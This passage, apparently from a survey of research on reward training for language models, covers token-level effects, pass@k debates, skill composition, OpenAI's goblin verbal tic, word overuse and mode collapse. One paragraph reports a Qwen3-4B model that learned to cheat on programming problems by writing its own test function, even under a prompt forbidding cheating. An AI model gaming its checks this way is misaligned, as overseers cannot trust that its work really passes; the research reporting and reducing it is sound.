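| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only the other four fifths of tokens made the 8-billion-parameter model much worse. Training on the forking tokens alone was enough in these runs, and in the larger models it worked better than training on all tokens. The researchers suggest that leaving out the tokens the model was confident about preserved more exploration, since average entropy stayed higher.

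*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports that training on a random fifth of the tokens reached 42.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.6 per cent for training on all of them. A random fifth includes its share of forking tokens and gives a noisier estimate of the same average update. So even if training on only the forking fifth is enough, that does not by itself show that forking tokens are special. Better evidence is the poor result without them and the improvement in the larger models.

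Meng and colleagues also tried weighting tokens differently during training. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent with extra weight on the predictions that were changing most, and to 44.9 per cent with extra weight on those changing least. Since opposite choices helped about equally, the experiment gives little evidence about which tokens training should target.

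The two Qwen studies differ on how much training changes tokens that the base model was confident about. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that training mainly adjusts the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain and barely affects the rest. After 1,360 steps, 87 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as in the base model. Meng and colleagues also found that most unchanged positions had low entropy, but the positions that DAPO changed included many where the base model had been confident. SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated at uncertain positions. In a direct comparison of two clipping limits, the looser one led to more changes at confident positions.

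The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. If a model switches from giving "So" a probability of 0.99 to giving "Wait" a probability of 0.99, its entropy stays the same, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is close to its maximum. Averages can also hide such reversals. Suppose 80 per cent of positions are confident, and training changes one in 50 of these and one in four of the uncertain ones. The confident positions are then very stable on average, but they account for about a quarter of all the changes.

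Other measurements support the idea that training changes the probabilities most where the base model is uncertain. In text written by the base model, Zhang and colleagues identified the 10 per cent of positions where training had changed the distribution most. A random position from this group had higher base-model entropy than a random position outside it about 95 per cent of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and the change in its log-probability. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a token with a probability near 1 has almost no room to rise.

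High entropy alone does not show that the choice of token matters, so *Reasoning Pattern Matters* tests possible forks by substituting another token and sampling several continuations.

### What a replacement brings with it

Reward training can teach a model a lot even if it changes only a few tokens, because the trained network does a large computation over all the text so far to choose each replacement. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters replaced about 8 per cent of the tokens written by a base model with 0.6 billion. With these replacements, the small model recovered most of the larger one's reasoning ability and did better than its own post-trained version. The share of tokens replaced is a poor measure of how much the two networks differ in what they have learned.

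Simple rules cannot replace that computation. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained model used "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" in place of certain section headings, its accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. The base model's entropy is a fairly good guide to where a change might help, but choosing the right token is harder.

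Akgül and colleagues show that a model can learn some of these choices from only 20 sampled answers to each of 50 problems. At high-entropy positions only, they raised the probabilities of tokens from correct answers and lowered those of tokens from wrong ones. They kept the other predictions close to the base model's. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 47.2 per cent on six mathematics tests, while two reward-trained versions averaged 41.0 and 48.5 per cent. Much of what a model learns from reward training thus seems to be which tokens to favour at these few positions, at least on these tests.

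Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, although Meng and colleagues found the same pattern on graduate-level science questions. Each of these tasks has a single correct answer that can be checked automatically. A learned reward for style could change many more positions, because almost any word can affect style. *What Broke & Why* also cautions that its measurements do not cover models that use tools over several turns.

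### How few changes can remove much variety

Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains twenty forks, each an even choice between two tokens, and all the other tokens are certain. The model can write about a million different answers. If training makes one token certain at every fork, the model can write only one answer, even though 98 per cent of its predictions are the same as before.

Zhang and colleagues measured some of this loss by counting distinct openings (the first 300 characters) among 16 answers to the same problem. The base model averaged 15.6, the trained model 3.2 and the combined model 9.7. The combined model also gave 8.8 distinct final answers, compared with 8.0 for the trained model, at nearly the same accuracy.

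When the two models' first choices differed, the combined model always used the trained model's. All its variety came from positions where the first choices agreed, because there it sampled from the base model. The trained model's lower variety suggests that it had become more certain at these positions too, and that this extra certainty contributed little to its accuracy.

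## Whether reward training finds new answers or only favours old ones

A model that has lost variety can still be right more often when it answers once. The loss matters more over many attempts at a problem, because a model that always takes the same approach gains little from trying again. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base and reward-trained models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, without teaching it new ones, though other researchers dispute this.

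### Measuring success over many attempts

Drawing only *k* answers per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Researchers therefore draw a larger number *n*, count the correct answers *c*, and average the following over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Each bracket is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from the number on top, so the fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are right and *k* is 5, the fraction is 56/252 and pass@5 is 0.78. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true value on average. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives 0.67, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

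Two models' curves can cross if one solves fewer problems but solves them more reliably. On a test of 100 problems, for example, a specialist model might solve 60 of them 90 per cent of the time and never solve the rest, while a generalist might be able to solve 90 of them, but each only 10 per cent of the time.

| Attempts | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 31.0% |
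| 10 | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| 16 | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| 256 | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Someone who reads a single answer is better off with the specialist. The generalist is more useful to someone who can reliably check many answers, and it also gives further reward training more problems to learn from.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other developers had trained with rewards on mathematics. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. On all six mathematics tests, the base models caught up with the trained versions and then overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming problems and mathematics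 problems with pictures.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
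| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, the success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, but the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by about 43, mostly after step 150. In a comparison of six training algorithms, the share of new problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 per cent, and some of the trained models did as well as the base model.

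On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Low entropy explains only part of the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the score stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much worse. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised its whole pass@k curve.

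Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model already contained the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's answers a perplexity as low as that of its own likelier answers. But a few very unlikely tokens may barely change the average over a long answer. Suppose the base model gives each of ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability 100 times lower than the trained model does, and the two models agree on the rest. The answer's perplexity is only about 5 per cent higher under the base model, but the whole answer is 10^20 times less likely.

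### Possible answers, rare answers and lost answers

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a base model could have written any answer. This does little to show whether reward training finds new answers. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. In their experiments, only top-p sampling made some texts impossible.

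A more useful question is whether anyone could find the answer in practice. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,024 attempts have a 64 per cent chance of producing a solution. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.1 per cent. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) use "empirical support" to mean the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold. The results of Yue and colleagues support the claim that the base models could already solve most of the problems their trained models solved, given a practical number of attempts, but they do not show that this must hold for every task or training method.

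Lee and colleagues cite a theorem that ordinary training with a reverse KL penalty cannot add correct answers to the empirical support, which is the set of answers whose probability is above a threshold. The limit comes from the theorem's assumption that answers below the threshold are too rare for training to detect, not from the penalty itself. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimum with a very small penalty weight β would solve it almost every time. But with groups of eight attempts, only about one group in 125,000 would contain a correct answer to reinforce.

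There is also good evidence that training makes some correct answers less likely, as the four lost AIME problems and the falling pass@256 suggest. The model can learn to solve other problems that it could not solve before at the same time, so a single pass@k curve shows only the net effect.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A wrong solution can end in the right number by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64 per cent of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such luck inflates the base models' success rates when many attempts are allowed.

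The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up as the number of attempts, *k*, increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

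Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding the final answer favours correct reasoning on average, if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 30 per cent of attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 per cent. The average reward is then 0.41. Attempts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of 0.49, and those with flawed reasoning have −0.21, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But an attempt that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning still earns the full reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, many right answers to easy training problems still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

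The recount weakens the case that the base model can solve more mathematics problems than its trained version, but it does not explain the programming results, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions to the problems that each model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small. The automatic judge checked far more solutions, but its mistakes can also add up over 1,024 attempts.

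### Longer training on more subjects

Many of the disputed experiments trained a model on a single subject for a few hundred steps. Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), a 2025 project by the chip company NVIDIA, tested whether models need longer training and more varied tasks. According to Yao and colleagues, its developers found that a model could reach new kinds of solutions as training continued. Wen and colleagues say the developers also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

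*Scaling Up RL*, a separate NVIDIA report, describes training of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The developers trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. From time to time they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model, because the KL penalty had begun to dominate the updates. Success at one attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but this measure cannot show whether the solutions were new.

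Yao and colleagues explain why longer training might help. Suppose a model's usual approach works 60 per cent of the time and a rare approach works 90 per cent of the time. At first, training mostly shifts probability from worse approaches to the usual one. Once the usual approach dominates, the average reward is close to 0.6, so the rare approach has an advantage of about 0.3, while the usual one has almost none. The rare approach can then spread, provided it is better than the usual one and the model still samples it. If both approaches always work, neither has an advantage and the rare one stays rare.

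Gains from longer training can also level off. In response, NVIDIA developed a follow-up method called BroRL, which samples more answers to each problem so that rare correct answers are more likely to appear.

The experiments with open models do not set an upper limit on what reward training can do. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and they suggest larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to go further.

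### Combining old skills

Controlled tasks test this more cleanly because researchers can choose which skills a model learns before reward training. Yuan and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform strings of text. According to *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), reward training taught a model to combine functions it already knew. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of these functions and rewarded only the final string. Reward training after supervised fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy on combinations of several lengths.

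Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reward training, models could solve games with more numbers than they had trained on, and could use arrangements of operations that did not appear in that training. However, the base model may already be able to produce an arrangement that is missing from the training set.

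*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives stronger evidence of a new ability. Its models learned to combine programming skills in tasks where their success rate was near zero before reward training. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found much weaker transfer. Models often scored above 69 per cent on the separate skills they had practised, but struggled with problems that needed two skills together. In both studies, success stayed near zero on most problems that needed a completely different kind of solution.

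The choice of training tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them. Training on sequences greatly improved performance on them and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations, but training on single operations did not reliably help with sequences.

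Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the examples a model sees before reward training matter too. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic problems in which the numbers had scrambled names. Some problems asked for the result of a calculation, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model first learned from example solutions that worked forwards, backwards or in a mixture of both directions. The researchers then trained it with rewards on longer problems:

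| Direction of the example solutions | Accuracy before rewards | Accuracy after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both directions quickly learned which one suited each type of problem. It also got better at carrying out each method but developed no new ones. In another test, the researchers rewarded the model for solving chains of three to five problems. It improved substantially if its earlier examples had included chains of two, but did not improve otherwise, even though it could solve the separate parts.

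Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. The difference may depend on whether the model sometimes succeeds at the combined task by chance before training, since reward training needs at least one success to reinforce.

### Learning from problems that almost always fail

If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of eight answers includes a correct one only 3 per cent of the time. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then trained it with GRPO. They repeated the process three times, choosing new problems each time.

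Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Ordinary training affected the models very differently. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent. Reward training therefore does not always lower pass@*k* at large *k*.

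With the new method, the five models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that they had previously failed in all 256 attempts. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the models must also have no longer been able to solve 38 problems that they could solve before. Some of the gain probably comes from the teacher's solutions, since imitation alone also raised the curve in Yue and colleagues' work. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. A DeepSeek model built for reasoning initially solved no AIME 2024 problems in one attempt, so part of the improvement may come from adapting to the test settings.

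Lee and colleagues keep the KL penalty but change the distribution to which it ties the model. They multiply each answer's reference probability by a guide value *q*, so the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto q(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

In the four-token example, giving C a guide value 7.5 times A's would make the two equally likely. In practice, nobody knows in advance which rare answers are correct, so Lee and colleagues use signals such as the model's entropy to decide where to encourage exploration. Their method improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 and pass@256 under three training algorithms.

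Developers can also train for pass@k directly, as Walder and Karkhanis proposed in 2025. A simple version samples *k* answers and rewards the whole set if at least one is correct. For a problem with success rate *p*, the gradient is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

With *k* at 8, the factor in front of ∇*p* is 5.6 for a problem solved 5 per cent of the time, 0.06 at 50 per cent and less than one in a million at 90 per cent. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. In the example with 100 problems, training for pass@1 would favour the specialist and training for pass@16 the generalist. The method should raise the curve at large *k*, but it may lower the success rate of single attempts. Lee and colleagues agree that such methods can improve diversity in practice.

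However, the factor is the same for every answer to a given problem, so C would still fall behind A. Training for pass@k slows this loss by nearly stopping the updates once the model solves a problem fairly often. Preserving several solutions to the same problem requires a reward that favours the rarer ones, as in MARA and IPS-GRPO.

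## How one reward made OpenAI's models talk about goblins

Developers also reward models for style, where no program can check whether an answer is right. In late 2025, ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces the habit to a reward for a playful personality.

### Finding the cause

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it spoke to them in an oddly familiar way. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A rare word can still be rare at 2.75 times its earlier rate, and the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

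The words became even more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". ChatGPT therefore used the word about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

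The prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of this gap. To find out whether training had widened it, OpenAI compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This figure does not show how much higher the scores were. The answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing "goblin" with another noun and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI reports no such test.

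### How a small preference becomes a habit

Suppose that in the four-token example, the text so far is "a stubborn little", and the next tokens are A "bug", B "problem", C "glitch" and D "goblin". Nothing else in the answer depends on the choice, but the reward model scores answers with "goblin" 0.1 higher, which corresponds, as before, to a 52.5 per cent preference among raters. The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of "goblin" by exp(0.1/β):

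| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of "goblin" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

A preference that hardly shows in any single comparison can thus produce a word in nearly every answer.

Training approaches this optimum gradually, and the Nerdy prompt probably sped up the process. The logits of likely tokens rise faster, so if the prompt makes "goblin" ten times as likely, the same advantage raises its logit about ten times as fast. GRPO can also magnify a small difference in reward. If one answer in a group of eight contains a goblin and scores 0.51 while the rest score 0.50, it gets the same advantage as a correct answer would if the other seven were wrong.

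### From one personality to other prompts

OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But it found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

Shared weights could produce this pattern, since rewarding a word in one context tends to raise its logit in others. Adding 1 to the logit of a rare token multiplies its probability by about 2.7, so 1 per cent becomes 2.7 per cent and 0.01 per cent becomes 0.027 per cent. If training added a similar amount to the logit in Nerdy and other responses, goblins would become more common everywhere, but most would still appear in Nerdy responses.

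In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to mention goblins, using imitation instead of rewards. They instructed Qwen3-4B to mention goblins while answering ordinary user requests, then fine-tuned each model on those answers under one fixed system prompt. They then tested both models under other system prompts.

How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39 per cent under the others. With the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, however, the habit mostly stayed where the researchers had trained it, with a gap of 62 percentage points. The order of training also mattered, as these averages over three training prompts show:

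| Goblin training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a special system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no added system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no added prompt, then with a special one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a special prompt barely raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts when done on its own, but raised it by over 20 points when it followed the general training. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a "default persona", the character a model adopts without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. They measured how far each training prompt moved the model's internal vectors from their default position. Across four habits and 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to spread less when learned under prompts that moved the vectors further, with an average correlation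 of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

These results suggest that a habit rewarded in one personality would spread more easily if the model had already learned it in ordinary conversation. They do not show that this happened at OpenAI, whose models are much larger and learned from rewards. Zhao and colleagues did test rewards on a different habit, cheating on programming problems, which Qwen3-4B did by writing its own test function. The trained model cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade cheating.

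A KL penalty can keep such a habit from spreading to other prompts if it is applied under the default prompt instead of the training prompt. With this penalty, the Qwen model trained as a "helpful assistant" still mentioned goblins in 61 per cent of answers under its training prompt, but in only 4.5 per cent under others. In the programming experiment, the same method cut cheating to at most 0.2 per cent under each of the four prompts tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

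### How old answers train new models

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. A reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model starts to mention goblins more often. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on its own answers, which makes the word even more likely.

Fine-tuning teaches a model to use each word about as often as its training examples do, so imitation alone need not make a word more common. The word can become more common if a reward also influences which answers become examples. If this selection raises the odds of "goblin" by half in every round, five rounds multiply them by 7.6. The word can also spread beyond Nerdy if Nerdy answers enter the training data without their prompt. Suppose "goblin" appears once per 10,000 ordinary answers and 78 times per 10,000 Nerdy answers. If a tenth of the new examples are Nerdy answers without the prompt,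 the model learns to use the word 8.7 times per 10,000 ordinary answers.

GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, which had encouraged the habit. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words. OpenAI also found that the model had verbal tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but that most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

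OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Nerdy produced two thirds of the goblins, so retiring it should have removed most of them from GPT-5.4, and their number did drop. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out examples containing them. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, it added an instruction to avoid creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt. An instruction changes the token probabilities only while it is in the text, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

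OpenAI makes a good case that the reward contributed, but it reports no comparison with a model trained without it. It is therefore unknown how much of the increase the reward caused, or how much came from reused answers. Counting a word also does not show how often it was out of place. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose reporting both the share of responses that contain an expression and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. They found few comparable measurements for models current in October 2026.

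### "Delve" and other overused words

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did, including "delve" and "intricate". "Delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 occurrences per million words. The words were much rarer in several collections of human text that resembled likely training data, so imitating such text did not seem to explain why ChatGPT overused them. Open models allow a closer look at whether preference training changes vocabulary.

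The evidence on human feedback was mixed. Llama 2 Chat, which had been through fine-tuning and preference training, assigned higher probabilities to abstracts written by ChatGPT than its base model did. But when 201 people in India rated pairs of abstracts, they slightly preferred those without the 21 words, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.174). They were clearly less keen on abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

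A follow-up by Juzek and Ward, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared how the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. Meta had trained the Instruct version on preference pairs, using DPO. This version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The ratio for "nuanced" is imprecise because the base model used the word only once or twice. Meta had also trained the Instruct version on example answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

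To test raters' preferences directly, the researchers had Llama Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts. They picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many more of the words that the Instruct model favoured, and left out versions with notorious words such as "delve". The raters came from English-speaking countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere, where companies often recruit people for this work. In 4,039 ratings, they chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

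A reward gap of 0.1 represents almost exactly this preference, so it could have a large effect under a weak KL penalty. However, the gap is for a whole abstract with many favoured words, and a single word would add less reward. The result is also less certain than its reported significance (p < 0.01) suggests. An analysis that allowed for differences between raters and between abstracts gave the same 52.4 per cent, but with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split remains possible. Raters preferred the version rich in favoured words in 54.5 per cent of comparisons without "nuanced" and in 46.6 per cent of those with it. A general liking for familiar text might also influence such choices.

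Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. They calculated how often a word appeared in a stretch of 50 words by a human (*H*), a base model (*B*) and an Instruct model (*I*). Their estimate of the shift due to preference training is

$$\min(I - H,\; I - B) - \max(0,\; B - H)$$

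If a word appears in 10 per cent of human-written stretches of text, 12 per cent of the base model's and 20 per cent of the Instruct model's, the shift is (20 − 12) − (12 − 10), or 6 percentage points. This subtracts the overuse already present in the base model.

Instruct models used "furthermore" in 7.7 percentage points more stretches of text than humans did, and an estimated 7.5 points of that difference arose after training on text prediction. Instruct models also overused "suggest" by 9.3 points, but base models already overused it by 9.6. Overall, instruct models were closer to human usage than their base models in five of the six families. But when only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted, they were further from it in four of the six.

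As in the Llama study, the measure cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning. The models also chose the most likely token every time, which can turn a slightly higher probability for a word into constant use of it. If "furthermore" has a probability of 0.51 at some position, the model always writes it there.

### One word everywhere, or fewer answers

A favoured word makes answers to different questions more alike, whereas mode collapse does this to different answers to the same question. The first effect can grow while the second shrinks. In the goblin table, when the probability of "goblin" rises from 0.02 to 0.13, the entropy at that position increases from 0.95 to 1.14 nats. It falls only when the word begins to crowd out the others.

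Whole answers can also stay varied when they share a verbal tic. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely replies to a request for a story, and training adds a goblin to each. The entropy is still log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but someone who reads stories on many subjects will keep seeing goblins. Conversely, a model could have no verbal tics and still give everyone the same plan in different words.

To detect an overused word, researchers therefore have to compare a model's answers to many prompts with human writing. They need many answers to the same prompt to detect a loss of variety, and neither OpenAI's account nor the studies of overused words examined such answers. The two problems also need different remedies, because filtering "goblin" out of the training data can make the word rarer but doesn't make a model suggest a wider range of plans.

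## Which training stage loses the variety: the Olmo 3 models

Researchers have blamed every stage of training after text prediction for making answers more alike. These stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training such as DPO, and reinforcement learning. Researchers suspected reinforcement learning first, partly because of a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one model.

### How reinforcement learning got the blame

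The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation, where a network that should draw many kinds of pictures sometimes learns to draw only a few. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term to language models. The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

The post compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. To the question "Are bugs real?", davinci gave varied replies, while text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often with token probabilities above 99 per cent. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon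 became nonsense. When someone rewrote a sentence in the middle of a reply, the continuation often still reached the same ending.

Eleven days later, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had fine-tuned it to imitate answers written by people, along with model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The best-known example of mode collapse therefore came from imitation. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly, because the top-rated answers came mostly from earlier models, and OpenAI did not say how it had trained those. In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in a model trained with RLHF.

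Reinforcement learning can cause collapse too. *Mysteries of mode collapse* retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning (PPO) and a learned reward model. For the task of following general instructions, they used existing models with similar training. Each model wrote 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. After reinforcement learning, answers to the same prompt were much less varied than after fine-tuning alone, and on some measures answers to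 different prompts were also more alike. Reinforcement learning also improved performance on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles instead of Reddit posts.

This seemed to confirm the original suspicion, but Kirk and colleagues measured the loss starting from the fine-tuned model, so they didn't count any variety that fine-tuning had already removed from the base model.

### Three lines of training from one base model

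The developers of Olmo 3 published a copy of the model after every training stage. This let Karouzos, Tan and Aletras start from the base model in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They compared 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, from three lines of training.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stage was DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

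The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model, which complicates the comparison.

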